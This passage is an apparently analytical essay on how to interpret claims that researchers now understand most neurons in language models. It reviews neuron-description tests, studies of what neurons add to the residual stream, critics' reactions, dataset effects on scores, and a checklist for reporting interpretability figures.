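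The group then tested 23 models and found that larger ones usually need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000, and the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to know why a model produced a particular word. At one minute per neuron, examining 286,000 neurons would take over six months without a break.

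A neuron is *concisely describable* if it has few distinct roles, which Tigges and colleagues call modes. To find a neuron's modes, they traced which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output, then grouped cases with similar connections. Most neurons have either a single mode or one with far more influence than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases by their connections is better than asking whether the texts seem related, because it depends less on the reader's imagination. The researchers also included random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons) as a baseline, which is a sensible way to check whether the method would find order in anything. They still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

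*Predictable* means that a written description is enough to work out what a neuron will do. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues gave them to a language model to use in three tests:

- It could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- It could imitate a neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to recover 73% of the damage that could be repaired after the researchers switched the neuron off.
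- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the language model is right about 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires but wrongly pick 4,995 others, so 98% of its picks would be wrong. Second, random text is an easy comparison. An explanation as vague as "something about ships" might be enough to separate passages about the Titanic from random text, but not from passages about the navy.

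Recovering damage is a harder test, because the description has to indicate how active the neuron will be at each token. Suppose switching a neuron off adds 0.12 to the loss, and even the best imitation could remove only 0.10 of that. An imitation that removes 0.073 recovers 73% of the recoverable damage and 61% of the total. The test covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model.

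### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons do as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists with a tool called the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

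One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing in both contexts.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are more spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. These findings are evidence against a code like the four-neuron one, in which a single neuron's contribution would belong to several unrelated concepts.

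The network could still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has much more need to compress information and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the signals that pass between them remain in superposition.

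In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's autoencoders had also done worse than a trained classifier, but neurons need no extra training or labels. Neurons also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

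### The critics

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

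Calling the essay a "hunch" was harsh but not absurd, because it describes itself as a working hypothesis. The word fits less well now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published their measurements. Finding hidden behaviour in an audit seems somewhat easier now, but there has been much less progress towards guaranteeing that a model is safe.

Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), hopes to understand models in a very demanding sense. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026), speaking only for himself, describes a plan to use facts about what a model has learned to estimate the probability that it will fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail in that way. A list of labelled neurons doesn't provide such an estimate.

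Hilton may have had another standard in mind, but an invented example shows how his figure and Cammarata's could both be true. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons. Researchers who could describe 900,000 of the neurons and explain how the neurons in 10 million of the pairs affect each other would understand 90% of the neurons but only 0.002% of the pairs.

### How the dataset changes the score

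A writer called testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Researchers wanted mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on ordinary text has passed only the easy part of the test. The post suggests trying gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strange strings that make models malfunction, the developers' instructions to the model, and messages designed to get round its safety rules. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it is more informative than just reading the prompt.

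The mix of test passages could have a large effect on the score. Suppose descriptions predict a neuron's activity correctly in 99% of ordinary passages but only 50% of messages designed to trick the model. The descriptions would score about 98% if 2% of the test passages were such messages, and about 75% if half were.

A subtler version of this problem can arise inside a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons look unusually selective, but only on those tokens. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

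### What each figure measures

The schema of explanation, model, audience and task, with a total added, shows how little these figures have in common.

| Figure | What is explained | By what | To whom and for what task | Out of what total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% (Cammarata) | What activates a neuron | Pictures made to activate it | Researchers, to recognise a theme | Neurons in the last layer of an improved image model |
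| About 90% (Cammarata) | A neuron's main job | A short label | Researchers, to recognise a theme | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B |
| 92.2% (Tigges and colleagues) | Nothing yet, only which activity the model can do without | Setting weak activations to zero | Nobody | Activations in the chosen experts, without the shared expert |
| 95% (Tigges and colleagues) | Whether a neuron fires in a passage | A written description | A language model, to tell such passages from random text | Passages in the test |
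| 73% (Tigges and colleagues) | How strongly a neuron fires at each token | A written description | A language model, to imitate the neuron | Repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| About 1% or less (Shone and Dunlap) | Neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once | The list of numbers each neuron adds | Researchers, to name the concepts | Sampled cases |
| Under 0.01% (Hilton, in *Media Monitor*) | The "inner workings" of the best models | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

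Several claims that seem to conflict are compatible. Hilton could accept that 90% of poles have one main job without changing his own figure. The sparsity test keeps 7.8% of the model's neurons when the shared expert is included and 18% when it is excluded. The "John" neuron has two jobs if researchers count what activates it and one if they count what it adds.

Other conflicts are real. Superposition and recursive generalization make opposite predictions about what a network does when it runs short of neurons. Researchers also disagree about autoencoders in image models. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder components respond to a range of things several times broader than single neurons do. Colin and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran experiments with people and concluded that learned components of this general kind are a better basis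 than neurons. Those experiments predate Cammarata's improved pictures, so repeating them with the new pictures would be a good way to find out who is right.

Potts and Cammarata also disagree about whether the outlook has improved. Results on problems that both had agreed were important might settle that, but labelling more neurons won't.

### What a claim of progress has to state

Anyone who claims that researchers understand a certain percentage of a network should state:

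- which model they studied, and which part of it;
- what they can explain, such as what activates a neuron, what it adds or what the whole model does as a result;
- what form the explanation takes, and who or what produced it;
- who or what has to use the explanation, and for which task;
- the total, both as a number and with a list of anything left out;
- how strong an activation must be to count, and when two inputs count as the same thing;
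- which data they used to write the explanations and which to test them;
- how well a suitable comparison does, such as an untrained network, a simpler method or just reading the prompt;
- how much the result might change with another sample or another judge.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats interpretability methods as statistical estimators, whose results need a margin of error, as poll results do. If researchers check 200 random poles and find that 180 have one main job, the true share is probably between 86% and 94%. That range accounts only for chance in which poles were sampled. If a second judge would have counted 140, their disagreement matters far more.

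The 95% figure comes closest to meeting these requirements. It means that, for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model given a written description of a neuron can tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text 95% of the time. The figure would be more informative if the comparison used passages on similar subjects and some of the unusual texts that testingthewaters suggests. The claim "We can now understand most neurons" leaves unclear what anyone can do with that understanding, or how they would find out if they were wrong.
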